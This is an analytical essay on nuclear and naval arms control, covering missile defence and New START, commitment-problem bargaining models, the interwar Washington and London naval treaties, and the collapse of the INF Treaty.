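American missile defences were still small when New START was signed. If two interceptors were fired at each warhead, the 30 interceptors could engage only 15 warheads, or about 1 per cent of the treaty's limit. The year before the signing, Barack Obama had also cancelled a plan to put ten long-range interceptors in Poland. Russia still insisted on a preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons, and declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces. In 2002 Russia was short of money and would probably have cut its arsenal anyway, so the Moscow Treaty required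 it to give up little.

China may be a better test of whether missile defence obstructs limits, because its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and the same number of interceptors would stop a larger share of its missiles. China has never agreed to limit its nuclear arsenal, and Perkovich lists surviving an American attack among China's reasons for building more missiles. But China also avoided limits before the United States had any working national missile defence, so this evidence is weak too.

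Russia's fear of missile defences is probably real. It has spent years developing Poseidon and other weapons that can get around them, and a government's spending is better evidence of its fears than its statements are. But such weapons also bring prestige, and Russia finds the fear useful in negotiations. On the evidence so far, missile defences have not prevented agreement, but they probably raise the number of warheads a state insists on keeping. They are therefore a more serious obstacle to deep cuts than to a ceiling of 1,550 warheads.

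### Bargains across different kinds of weapons

Perkovich suggests that the United States offer China talks on trading missile interceptors against missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. The difficulty is deciding how many missiles should count as equal to one interceptor. In the example of Arden and Belmar, each interceptor stops about 0.4 warheads on average, as long as Belmar fires more warheads than Arden can engage. To offset one more interceptor, Belmar would need two more warheads in its arsenal if 20 per cent survive an attack, but eight if only 5 per cent do. If each warhead has four good decoys, both numbers fall by four-fifths. Neither government is likely to tell the other how many of its missiles would survive or how good its decoys are.

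Acton and colleagues avoid the problem by not asking for a trade in numbers. They would confine the successor to New START to strategic offensive arms, so as not to overload the talks, and deal with other weapons through separate political promises:

- Twice a year, the United States and Russia would confidentially tell each other how many sea-launched cruise missiles and non-nuclear sea-launched gliders they had deployed, but not which ships carried them.
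- Russia would watch one test of each of two American interceptors and measure its top speed with its own instruments. This would help it judge whether interceptors based in Europe could catch its long-range missiles.
- The United States would promise not to put offensive missiles in its European interceptor launchers.

These measures would not limit what either state could build. They would help most if Russia is overestimating American capabilities, since accurate figures might then persuade it to keep fewer warheads. Knowing the speed of today's interceptors will not reassure Russia much if it is worried about what the United States might build in ten years. Acton and colleagues acknowledge that Moscow wants legally binding guarantees on missile defence and is sceptical of political promises, but argue that Russia cannot force the United States to accept such a treaty, so any agreement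 would have to start with political promises.

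## Why does a shift in power break an arms agreement?

An arms agreement fixes weapons limits for years, but the states that signed it keep growing at different speeds. A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years will want better terms then, and its rival can foresee this when they sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power or incentives change.

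### A promise that a rising state cannot make

The argument comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalized it. Both papers are about war, but the argument also applies if "conflict" includes leaving a treaty and rearming, as it does for Coe and Vaynman.

Suppose Arden and Belmar again divide something worth 1 in each period, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Arden is stronger today, so conflict now would be worth 6 to Arden and 3 to Belmar, and would destroy the remaining 1. But Belmar is growing stronger, and from the next period conflict would be worth 6.5 to Belmar and 2.5 to Arden.

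Many divisions would suit both states better than conflict. If Arden received 0.62 in every period, for example, it would have 6.2 in total and Belmar 3.8. But Belmar would not keep to this once it could get 6.5 through conflict. The most it can credibly promise Arden from the next period onwards is 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, which is worth 3.15 today. Even if Belmar hands over the whole unit this period, Arden gets 1 + 3.15 = 4.15 by waiting and 6 by acting now, so it acts now.

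In Powell's general form, the bargain fails when

*D* > 1 + *δ*(*B* − *R*)

where *D* is the declining state's conflict value now, *B* is the total value and *R* is the rising state's conflict value after the shift. If *r* is the rising state's conflict value today, the same condition can be written as

*δR* − *r* > *B* − (*D* + *r*)

The left side is how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what conflict would destroy. In the example, the shift is 2.85 and the loss from conflict is 1.

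Neither state in this story is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the two agree about their relative strength, and that the declining state acts because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army in roughly this way, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia.

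The argument is weaker for arms races than for wars. Arden gets its 6 only if it can lock in a gain while it is strong. Winning a war may lock in a gain, but a lead in warships lasts only until the rival builds enough ships to catch up. A declining state therefore has less reason to race early than to fight early.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) adds that the risk of preventive war depends on where the new power comes from. Rapid economic growth can lead to preventive war even if everyone can see it, but most large and rapid shifts come from arming. If Arden could see Belmar begin to arm, it could threaten to attack at once, and the threat would deter Belmar from starting. Arming therefore leads to preventive war only when the rival observes it imperfectly. Belmar may then hope to finish arming before Arden finds out, and Arden may attack on suspicion. A well-monitored arms limit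 can prevent sudden shifts that come from secret arming, but it does not slow a rival's economic growth.

### Who rises and who leaves

Suppose a treaty allows Arden 100 missiles and Belmar 60, in line with their strength when they signed. If Belmar's economy then overtakes Arden's, Belmar may demand 100 missiles and threaten to leave if it does not get them. Arden can save the treaty by agreeing to new terms. The treaty ends if Arden refuses, perhaps because it thinks Belmar is bluffing or expects Belmar to demand 140 next.

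Arden may also see the change coming and leave first, while it can still outbuild Belmar. In that case, the state losing power is the one that withdraws, so an observer who looks only at who gave notice may misread the cause.

The rising power may also be a state outside the agreement. If a third state, Corvin, builds 150 missiles, the balance between Arden and Belmar has not changed, but both must now keep fewer missiles than a state that never signed. If Corvin threatens only Arden, Arden will want a higher limit, and Belmar will probably object because the extra missiles could also hit Belmar. American officials made a similar complaint about China before the United States left the INF Treaty. Fearon and Powell's models have only two states, so they do not describe this problem directly.

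The prospect of decline can also lead a state to sign a treaty. If the treaty really would hold Belmar to 60 missiles, Arden should want it more as Belmar grows. The interwar naval treaties began with a similar calculation.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In 1921 the United States had more room to expand its fleet than any other naval power. Japan had increased its naval budget almost fivefold since 1917 but could not afford the fleet it had planned. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022), by a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, describes how Japan came to the Washington conference demanding 70 per cent of American tonnage and accepted 60. Japanese naval officials had concluded that their country could not match the United States in an open race. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought an inferior ratio was to Japan's advantage because it would restrain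 two much richer powers. Britain also doubted that it could afford to outbuild the United States, and accepted equal tonnage.

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the caps to smaller ships.

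| Type of ship | Year of limit | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
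| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers each. Neither country joined the 1930 limits on smaller ships.

The ratio was less unfavorable to Japan than it looks. The Washington treaty also barred new fortifications and naval bases in many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would have been far from a good repair yard. The United States also had two oceans to guard. If it had kept half its capital-ship tonnage in the Pacific, Japan's 315,000 tons would have exceeded the American tonnage there by a fifth.

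The 1922 limits left a gap for warships smaller than battleships. The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches, so a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked just within those limits. Britain and Japan shifted much of their effort to these cruisers. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and intended these ships as substitutes for battleships. The treaty left a smaller gap for aircraft carriers, because its definition covered only those above 10,000 tons.

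The London treaty closed both gaps. It counted carriers of any size, and it capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's total allowance in these smaller classes was 69.8 per cent of the American total, almost exactly the share it had asked for in 1921. Japan's limit for heavy cruisers was 60 per cent of the American one, but the terms were more generous at first. The United States planned to have only 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935, totalling 150,000 tons, and promised not to complete the other three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until the sixteenth was ready, Japan could have 72 per cent of the American tonnage.

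### Japan's notice and the escalator clause

In 1931 Japan seized Manchuria, violating the Nine-Power Treaty. The signatories of that treaty, a companion to the Washington naval treaty, had promised to respect China's territory. By November 1934 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, was calling for a "common upper limit" for all navies instead of ratios, according to Papers Past's *No Ratios*. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reports his claim that Japan would discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted a common maximum.

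Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934. In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. Under the treaty, notice from any one party was enough to end the limits for all five after two years, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The American secretary of state replied that states were entitled to equal security, which did not require equal armaments (Hull, 1934, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*). The argument was self-serving but had some force. With equal fleets, Japan could have kept its whole navy in the western Pacific, where it would have been twice as strong as the American fleet if the United States had left half its ships in the Atlantic.

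Germany was meanwhile becoming a naval power again, outside both the Washington and London limits, and Britain made a separate naval agreement with it in 1935. Germany's return gave Britain another reason to want freedom to build warships, but it cannot explain Japan's notice, which came first.

The London treaty tried to deal with outsiders of this kind through an "escalator clause". If a state not bound by the limits on smaller ships built enough of them to materially affect a party's security, that party could raise its own tonnage after explaining why, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion. The clause preserved the ratio, but it also allowed one rivalry to increase building by countries outside it. If Britain had responded to French building by adding 10 per cent, or 19,220 tons, to its light cruisers, Japan could have added 10,045 tons and the United States 14,350, although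 neither was worried about France.

The last naval treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, set no ratios or total tonnages. An American witness told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them (testimony reproduced by ibiblio). Japan had walked out, and Italy had not signed. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (National Library of New Zealand, 1936) mainly limited the size and guns of individual ships. A battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

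A new escalator clause let each party depart from the size and gun limits as far as it judged necessary if a country outside the treaty built, ordered or bought a ship that exceeded them. Unlike the 1930 clause, it did not tie the parties' increases to one another. Japan stayed out of the treaty, so the gun limit rose. Military Wiki records that the United States completed its North Carolina class with 16-inch guns after designing it for 14-inch ones, and that in 1938 the parties raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let the parties build most of what they wanted, which kept the treaty in force a little longer, until war ended it in September 1939.

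### Why did Japan leave?

One explanation is that the balance of power had moved in Japan's favour. Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties allowed, while Japan had built steadily. John H. Maurer, a naval historian quoted by Costlow (not the Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*), argues that slow American and British rearmament tempted Japanese naval leaders to think they could rival both fleets. On this view, Japan was a rising power demanding better terms.

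Japan, however, was rising only in ships afloat. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's economy in 1921 at 18 per cent of the American one. As Katō Tomosaburō had seen, a country in that position gains a great deal from a treaty that holds its rival to ten ships for every six of its own. Leaving the treaty exposed Japan to the open race it had signed to avoid. The commitment problem also does not explain why a state that was still rising would hurry. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that standard models predict that such states will keep the peace while they grow, and that Japan and Germany did not.

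Japan's conduct makes more sense if its leaders believed that their advantage was temporary. A Japanese government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn and that Japan would eventually have to surrender "without a fight". This is almost exactly the fear in Fearon's model, and Japan attacked three months later. But the paper explains the attack better than the notice of 1934. By 1941 the naval limits had not been in force for nearly five years, and the United States was rearming partly because of what Japan had done in the meantime.

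Japanese domestic politics explains the timing better. On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, a senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Costlow links anger over the ratio to the political assassinations that followed. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings" when the government decided to end the treaty, and said naval chiefs sent the news by wireless to every squadron commander. The industrial facts that had persuaded Katō Tomosaburō in 1922 had not changed much by 1934, but the government seems to have been listening to different officers.

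Technology explains little of why the Washington naval treaty broke down. The treaty capped aircraft carriers in 1922, before anyone knew how important they would be, and provided for a conference after eight years to consider "technical and scientific developments". The London treaty then brought cruisers and small carriers under the limits. Japan's note of 1934 did call for abolishing or severely limiting "aggressive war vessels", but its main complaint was about the 60 per cent ratio, and no new weapon had made that ratio less adequate.

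The collapse of the wider political settlement probably mattered more. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman distinguishes arms control that forms part of a political settlement from arms control that sets only technical limits. The Washington conference had attempted a political settlement, with separate treaties on China and on consultation in a crisis. Japan broke the China treaty three years before it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. A fleet large enough to defend Japan might not be large enough to protect a growing empire in China from American interference. Maurer goes further and argues that Britain and the United States made a serious strategic blunder by trying to preserve the naval limits after the politics behind them had changed.

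These explanations are compatible but not equally important. Japan had reason to leave the treaty because of its aims in China and the navy's influence at home, and slow American warship building made leaving look safe. A shift in power explains why countries signed the treaty in 1922 at least as well as it explains why Japan left in 1934.

### When do agreements survive a shift?

Whether a shift in power breaks an agreement depends heavily on how fast it happens. In the earlier example, power moved from Arden to Belmar in a single period. If the same shift took five equal steps, Belmar could give Arden the whole unit in each of the first five periods and 0.35 in every period afterwards. This stream would be worth about 6.16 to Arden, more than the 6 it could get by acting at once, and neither state would gain by breaking the bargain at any later step. With only four steps, the best such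 offer would be worth about 5.74, and Arden would still act.

A bargain can also survive a sudden shift if conflict is harmful enough. If conflict today were worth only 4 to Arden, it would accept the 4.15 it could get by waiting. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that this condition is missing among today's great powers, whose leaders have not seen failure to agree as harmful enough to worry about. Powell describes a separate danger that exists even when power is stable. If deterring an attack means paying for large forces indefinitely, a state may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. Arms limits reduce that danger by making deterrence cheaper.

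Fearon points out that a rising state may also have good reason to give up some of its new strength, since doing so may save it from attack. Before the First World War, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An arms treaty can serve the same purpose if it covers the weapons that the rising state would otherwise build.

A declining state may also be unsure whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models this situation and finds that limited containment makes the rising state's friendly behaviour more believable, because a hostile state then gains less by faking it. The declining state may learn enough from this behaviour to avoid preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

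Some treaties have survived large shifts in power. Britain had long been the leading naval power, yet it accepted equal tonnage with the United States in 1922 instead of racing while it still had a lead. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the ABM Treaty lasted until 2002 and the INF Treaty until 2019. A declining state is most dangerous to a treaty while it still has an advantage to use, and Russia in the 1990s was short of money and had little prospect of improving its position by racing.

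### Are ratios more fragile than equal ceilings?

A ratio such as 10 to 6 is a public ranking, and politicians in the lower-ranked country can exploit the insult. In 1935 and 1936, the two top-ranked naval powers wanted to keep the ratios and the three below them did not. Hurt pride could explain this, but the pattern is not good evidence of it, because it would also appear if each government had simply wanted a larger share.

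Equal ceilings avoid the insult of a lower limit, and New START's equal limits lasted for the treaty's full term. But comparing New START with the naval treaties is unfair, because the United States and Russia already had long-range nuclear forces of similar size and neither gave up much by accepting an equal ceiling. When one state is much richer than the other, an equal ceiling mainly restrains the richer state, which will probably refuse to sign. Equality in one category of weapon may not satisfy the weaker state either. Japan had full parity in submarines from 1930 and still left the naval treaties.

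Both kinds of limit share the weakness that their numbers stay fixed while power shifts. A treaty could instead increase a rising state's share in small steps on fixed dates, so that neither side had to renegotiate the whole agreement. The London treaty accidentally did the opposite. The last three American heavy cruisers were due between 1936 and 1938, so Japan's share of heavy cruiser tonnage could have fallen from 72 per cent to 60 in those years. This gave its navy one more reason to want the limits gone by the end of 1936.

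## Did China's missiles or Russia's violation end the INF Treaty?

When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he complained that Russia was violating it and that China, which had never joined, was building the kind of missile it banned. The treaty's end is a case of cheating if Russia's violation drove his decision, but if China's missiles did, it is a case of a rising outsider making a limit unacceptable to a state that had kept it.

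The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Each had to permanently give up its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, they had three years to destroy the missiles, the launchers and the supporting equipment. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the totals at 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems.

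The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty bound only the United States, Russia and the other Soviet successor states. It was mainly a bargain about Europe, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains. The Soviet SS-20 could hit most NATO countries but not the United States, and some allies doubted that Washington would risk its own cities to avenge theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate.

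### The 9M729

Russia's violation involved the 9M729 cruise missile and took advantage of a testing rule. The treaty allowed a state to test a naval or air-launched missile on land if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight looked lawful by itself. But the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, so a short flight from a mobile launcher did not make the 9M729 a short-range missile.

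This method of testing helps explain why the United States took so long to object. It saw tests from 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the missile could at first have been a lawful naval or air-launched one. According to press reports, the Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013. The administration published its finding that Russia had violated the treaty in July 2014, and the State Department repeated the finding every year until 2018. By early 2017 Russia had begun deploying the missile.

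Russia denied everything at first and complained that the United States gave no details. After Washington named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said it was an upgraded Iskander that had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania. The US Navy uses launchers of this kind to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range of about 1,600 kilometres.

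In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire such missiles. American officials refused, because nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it, and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, but no American or NATO officials attended.

The United States never published its flight data, so outsiders have to take its finding partly on trust, but it is much more believable than Russia's denial. The Obama administration reached that finding even though a Russian violation was awkward for its arms control plans, and the Trump administration agreed. NATO's defence ministers also accepted the finding. In June 2019 they urged Russia to return to compliance and save the treaty, and said that NATO had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles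 in Europe.

Russia's accusation about the launchers was weaker, but not baseless. In 2026 the United States flew a ground launcher to Norway. *Russia warns US over missile system deployment in Norway* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that the launcher is based on the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that Russia was worrying about something technically possible, though it does not prove that the Romanian site could have fired Tomahawks in 2019.

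### The neighbours outside the treaty

Russia complained about states outside the treaty long before Trump did. The former Pentagon official Eric Edelman describes two exchanges about the treaty in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a paper for CSBA, a Washington research institute. In 2005 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested so strongly about the treaty that his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, joked that the United States would leave if Russia left first. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Gates replied, "You are on your own." In February of that year, Vladimir Putin said in Munich that the treaty was outdated because it bound Russia and the United States while other countries could build what they liked.

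In October 2007 the United States and Russia issued a joint statement at the United Nations in support of opening the INF Treaty to all states. No other country was willing to sign.

China had little reason to join the treaty because it relied on the missiles the treaty banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, testified that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would have breached the treaty if China had been a party. China would have had to scrap nearly all of that force, while the United States and Russia, which had destroyed their banned missiles years earlier, would have given up nothing more. They would also have kept their missiles on ships and aircraft, where China was weaker. The terms had been roughly fair between Washington and Moscow, which had both built these missiles for Europe, but would have been very unequal for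 China.

Edelman thinks Russia decided to build forbidden missiles around 2008, after its proposal for a worldwide ban had failed. On this account, China helped to end the treaty by giving Russia a reason to cheat, whatever Washington thought about Asia. But Coats dated the start of the 9M729's development to the mid-2000s. If he was right, Russia was already working on the missile when it proposed the ban, so the proposal's failure cannot have started the programme. Fear of its neighbours still could have, since Ivanov was complaining about them by 2005.

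Russia's secrecy is harder to explain if it wanted the missile only for Asia. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, so Russia could have withdrawn openly and aimed its new missiles at any country. By cheating instead, it kept the United States bound by the treaty. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, told Congress in March 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO facilities. Russia may well have wanted it for both purposes.

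### Why did China's missiles matter to the United States?

The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) notes that a Tomahawk fired from southern Japan could reach targets along much of China's eastern coast. A Chinese missile with the same range can reach the American bases in southern Japan. Guam, about 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, is also well within the range band the treaty covered. China could therefore threaten the runways and ports that the United States would need in a war over Taiwan, while the treaty barred the United States from putting similar missiles on land in response.

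Harris's figure does not measure this threat very well. It counts every missile with a range above 500 kilometres, including those that can reach Taiwan but no American base. It also compares China's force with a rule China never accepted, so it is better evidence of why China would not join than of what the United States needed.

The strongest argument that the United States did not need ground-launched missiles is that it already had air- and sea-launched ones. Typhon, a launcher the US Army has since brought into service, fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6, both of which the Navy was using before the treaty ended. The treaty had therefore kept the United States from launching these missiles from land, but not from having them.

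The main advantage of a launcher on land is cost. The missile costs about the same wherever it is fired from, but a lorry is far cheaper than a destroyer or a bomber. A launcher on land can also hide in rough terrain and reload from a store nearby, whereas a destroyer normally has to return to port to reload. And each Tomahawk on a ship takes up a launch tube that could hold an interceptor to defend the ship.

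The United States can keep ships in the Pacific without anyone's permission, but it needs a host country for launchers on land. In November 2018 several senators proposed withholding money for new missiles until the administration named an ally that had formally agreed to host them. Ground-launched missiles would have made it cheaper to threaten China with many weapons, but it is much less clear that the United States needed them.

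### What did the Trump administration say?

The administration's explanation changed over 20 months.

| Date | Statement | Reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Results of a review of the treaty | Keep the treaty and press Russia to comply |
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces withdrawal | Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gives Russia 60 days to comply | Russia's "material breach" |
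| August 2019 | Pentagon statement as the treaty ends | Russia's deliberate violation |

Under the 2017 policy, the United States would study new ground-launched missiles and stop if Russia complied with the treaty. The treaty allowed this research as long as the United States did not test or build the missiles. Thomas Shannon, a senior diplomat, called the treaty "a pillar of international security". Ten months later, Trump announced that the United States was leaving and would have to develop the missiles.

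Nothing Russia or China did in those ten months explains the reversal. Russia had begun deploying the 9M729 a year before the review ended, and Harris had testified about China eight months before it ended. The more obvious change was in the White House, where John Bolton, a long-standing critic of arms control treaties, became national security adviser in April 2018. Both causes had existed for years, but they led to withdrawal only after the president changed advisers or changed his mind.

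The formal statements mention only Russia, but they are not good evidence that China was unimportant. A breach gave the United States legal grounds to suspend the treaty at once, and NATO governments could much more easily support a complaint about Russian missiles in Europe than one about Chinese missiles in Asia. Trump had less reason to choose his words for lawyers and allies, so his remark may be a better guide to his motives. The U.S. Department of Defense said in August 2019 that its missile programmes were still in their early stages because the United States had complied so strictly with the treaty. That does not suggest the government had spent years preparing to leave it.

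### Where have the missiles gone since 2019?

We would expect the United States to want its new missiles in Asia if it left the treaty mainly because of China, and in Europe if it left mainly because of Russia. So far, the American launchers have spent far more time in Asia.

The US Army brought Typhon to Japan in September 2025, and again in June 2026, when it placed the system on a Japanese base for the first time. In October it moved the launchers into storage at Kadena, the large American air base on Okinawa. Officials told Japan that the deployment was not permanent and that the unit operating Typhon would not be stationed there, according to a Kyodo report carried by Sputnik. The mayor of Kadena was not reassured, because nobody had given an end date, and he protested (Xinhua, *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system*, 2026). The Army also has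 launchers in the Philippines, where it fired a Tomahawk in May (Chavez, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*, 2026). *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* (Gomez, 2026) had already reported that more were on the way.

US missile deployments in Europe have mostly remained plans. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would temporarily station a unit with Typhon in Germany. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had in effect shelved the idea by May 2026. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) summarises a media report that attributed this to Pentagon fears of provoking Russia. Germany now intends to buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, according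 to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Russia condemned the launcher in Norway as a threat to Moscow, but a Norwegian military spokesman said in tu.no's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag* (2026) that it was there for a couple of hours during an exercise.

This pattern fits the view that China mattered more, but it is weak evidence about 2019. It shows where the United States found the missiles useful several years later, under two presidents and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Deployment also depends on which allies will accept the launchers. The German plan shows that at least one administration wanted them in Europe too.

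After the treaty ended in 2019, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying ground-launched missiles of the ranges the treaty had banned. It formally ended the moratorium in August 2025, and The Insider reports that Russia's foreign ministry cited Typhon's appearance in the Asia-Pacific among its reasons. But if the American finding was right, Russia had already deployed a missile of this kind before the moratorium began, so the moratorium did not restrain it much.

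Nine months before it ended the moratorium, Russia had also fired a new ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes the missile as the first two stages of an intercontinental missile with a new payload, and estimates that it can carry up to six warheads about 3,500 kilometres. The US government says Russia based it on an older missile, the RS-26, which had also caused a dispute while the treaty was in force.

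Under the treaty, a ballistic missile's range was the longest distance over which a state had tested it. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, which made it an intercontinental missile covered by New START rather than the INF Treaty. Russia then flew it twice over only 2,050 kilometres. American senators had foreseen this possibility in 1988, and the treaty's chief negotiator, Maynard Glitman, had told them that a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres would take a missile out of the ban. The State Department later qualified his answer, saying that a missile tested at long range with one warhead and then at medium range with several might count as a new type and be illegal. The last RS-26 test reportedly carried a new payload that may have had several warheads, but the United States never accused Russia of a violation over it.

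Russia was therefore testing one missile that broke the treaty and another that came close to evading it, years before the United States left. It is hard to believe that Russia built its present missiles only because the United States withdrew, although the withdrawal did remove Russia's reason to hide them.

Russia's Oreshnik force is still small. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in early December 2026 that Russia had at most ten of the missiles, was not mass-producing them, and had fired them at Ukraine three times, according to Charter97. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, quotes the service's chief as saying that parts of an Oreshnik brigade are in Belarus. The site that Lewis and two colleagues identified there is five kilometres from the Russian border. Moving a missile that short a distance adds almost nothing to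 its reach when its range is 3,500 kilometres, so the purpose is probably political.

### Would either cause have been enough alone?

The United States would probably not have left the INF Treaty in 2019 if Russia had been complying. Gates refused to discard the treaty in 2007, although Russia was practically inviting him to. The Obama administration wanted to keep it throughout China's build-up, and the Trump administration still did in December 2017. Leaving while Russia was complying would also have caused a serious quarrel with NATO, which was still trying to save the treaty in June 2019.

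That answer may not hold for later years. Russia's compliance had not kept the United States in the ABM Treaty, and by 2019 China's missiles were a much larger and more certain threat than North Korea's had been in 2002. If Russia had complied with the INF Treaty, the United States might well have asked for an exception for Asia in the 2020s, and left if Russia refused.

It is less certain what the United States would have done about the violation if China had had no such missiles. It stayed in the treaty for four and a half years after publishing its finding. The defence secretary, James Mattis, said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", which suggests that the United States could have tolerated it longer. The United States had also stayed in the ABM Treaty in the 1980s despite the illegal Soviet radar. But the Soviet Union eventually dealt with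 that complaint, while Russia would not admit that the 9M729 was illegal.

Congress was also losing patience with Russia. The House of Representatives passed a bill for 2018 that would have stopped the ban from binding the United States under American law if the president confirmed Russia's violation. The final version left this out but ordered the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile. By October 2018 Mattis himself was calling the situation "untenable". Even without China, the United States would probably have suspended the treaty within a few years unless Russia gave up the missile.

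Russia's violation therefore comes closer to being the decisive cause. China's missiles made leaving more attractive, since they gave the United States a use for the weapons the treaty banned, and they may have hastened the decision. Edelman finds it understandable that the United States would not stay in a treaty that limited only two countries when only one of them was complying. That argument relies on both facts, but the United States had accepted a two-country treaty for three decades and left only after Russia violated it.

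## Why has no agreement replaced New START?

New START allowed one extension. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to it in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, which gave the United States and Russia five years to negotiate a successor. They never began formal negotiations, and no inspections took place during those five years.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and flight bans kept its own from reaching the United States. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that November. On 31 January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation.

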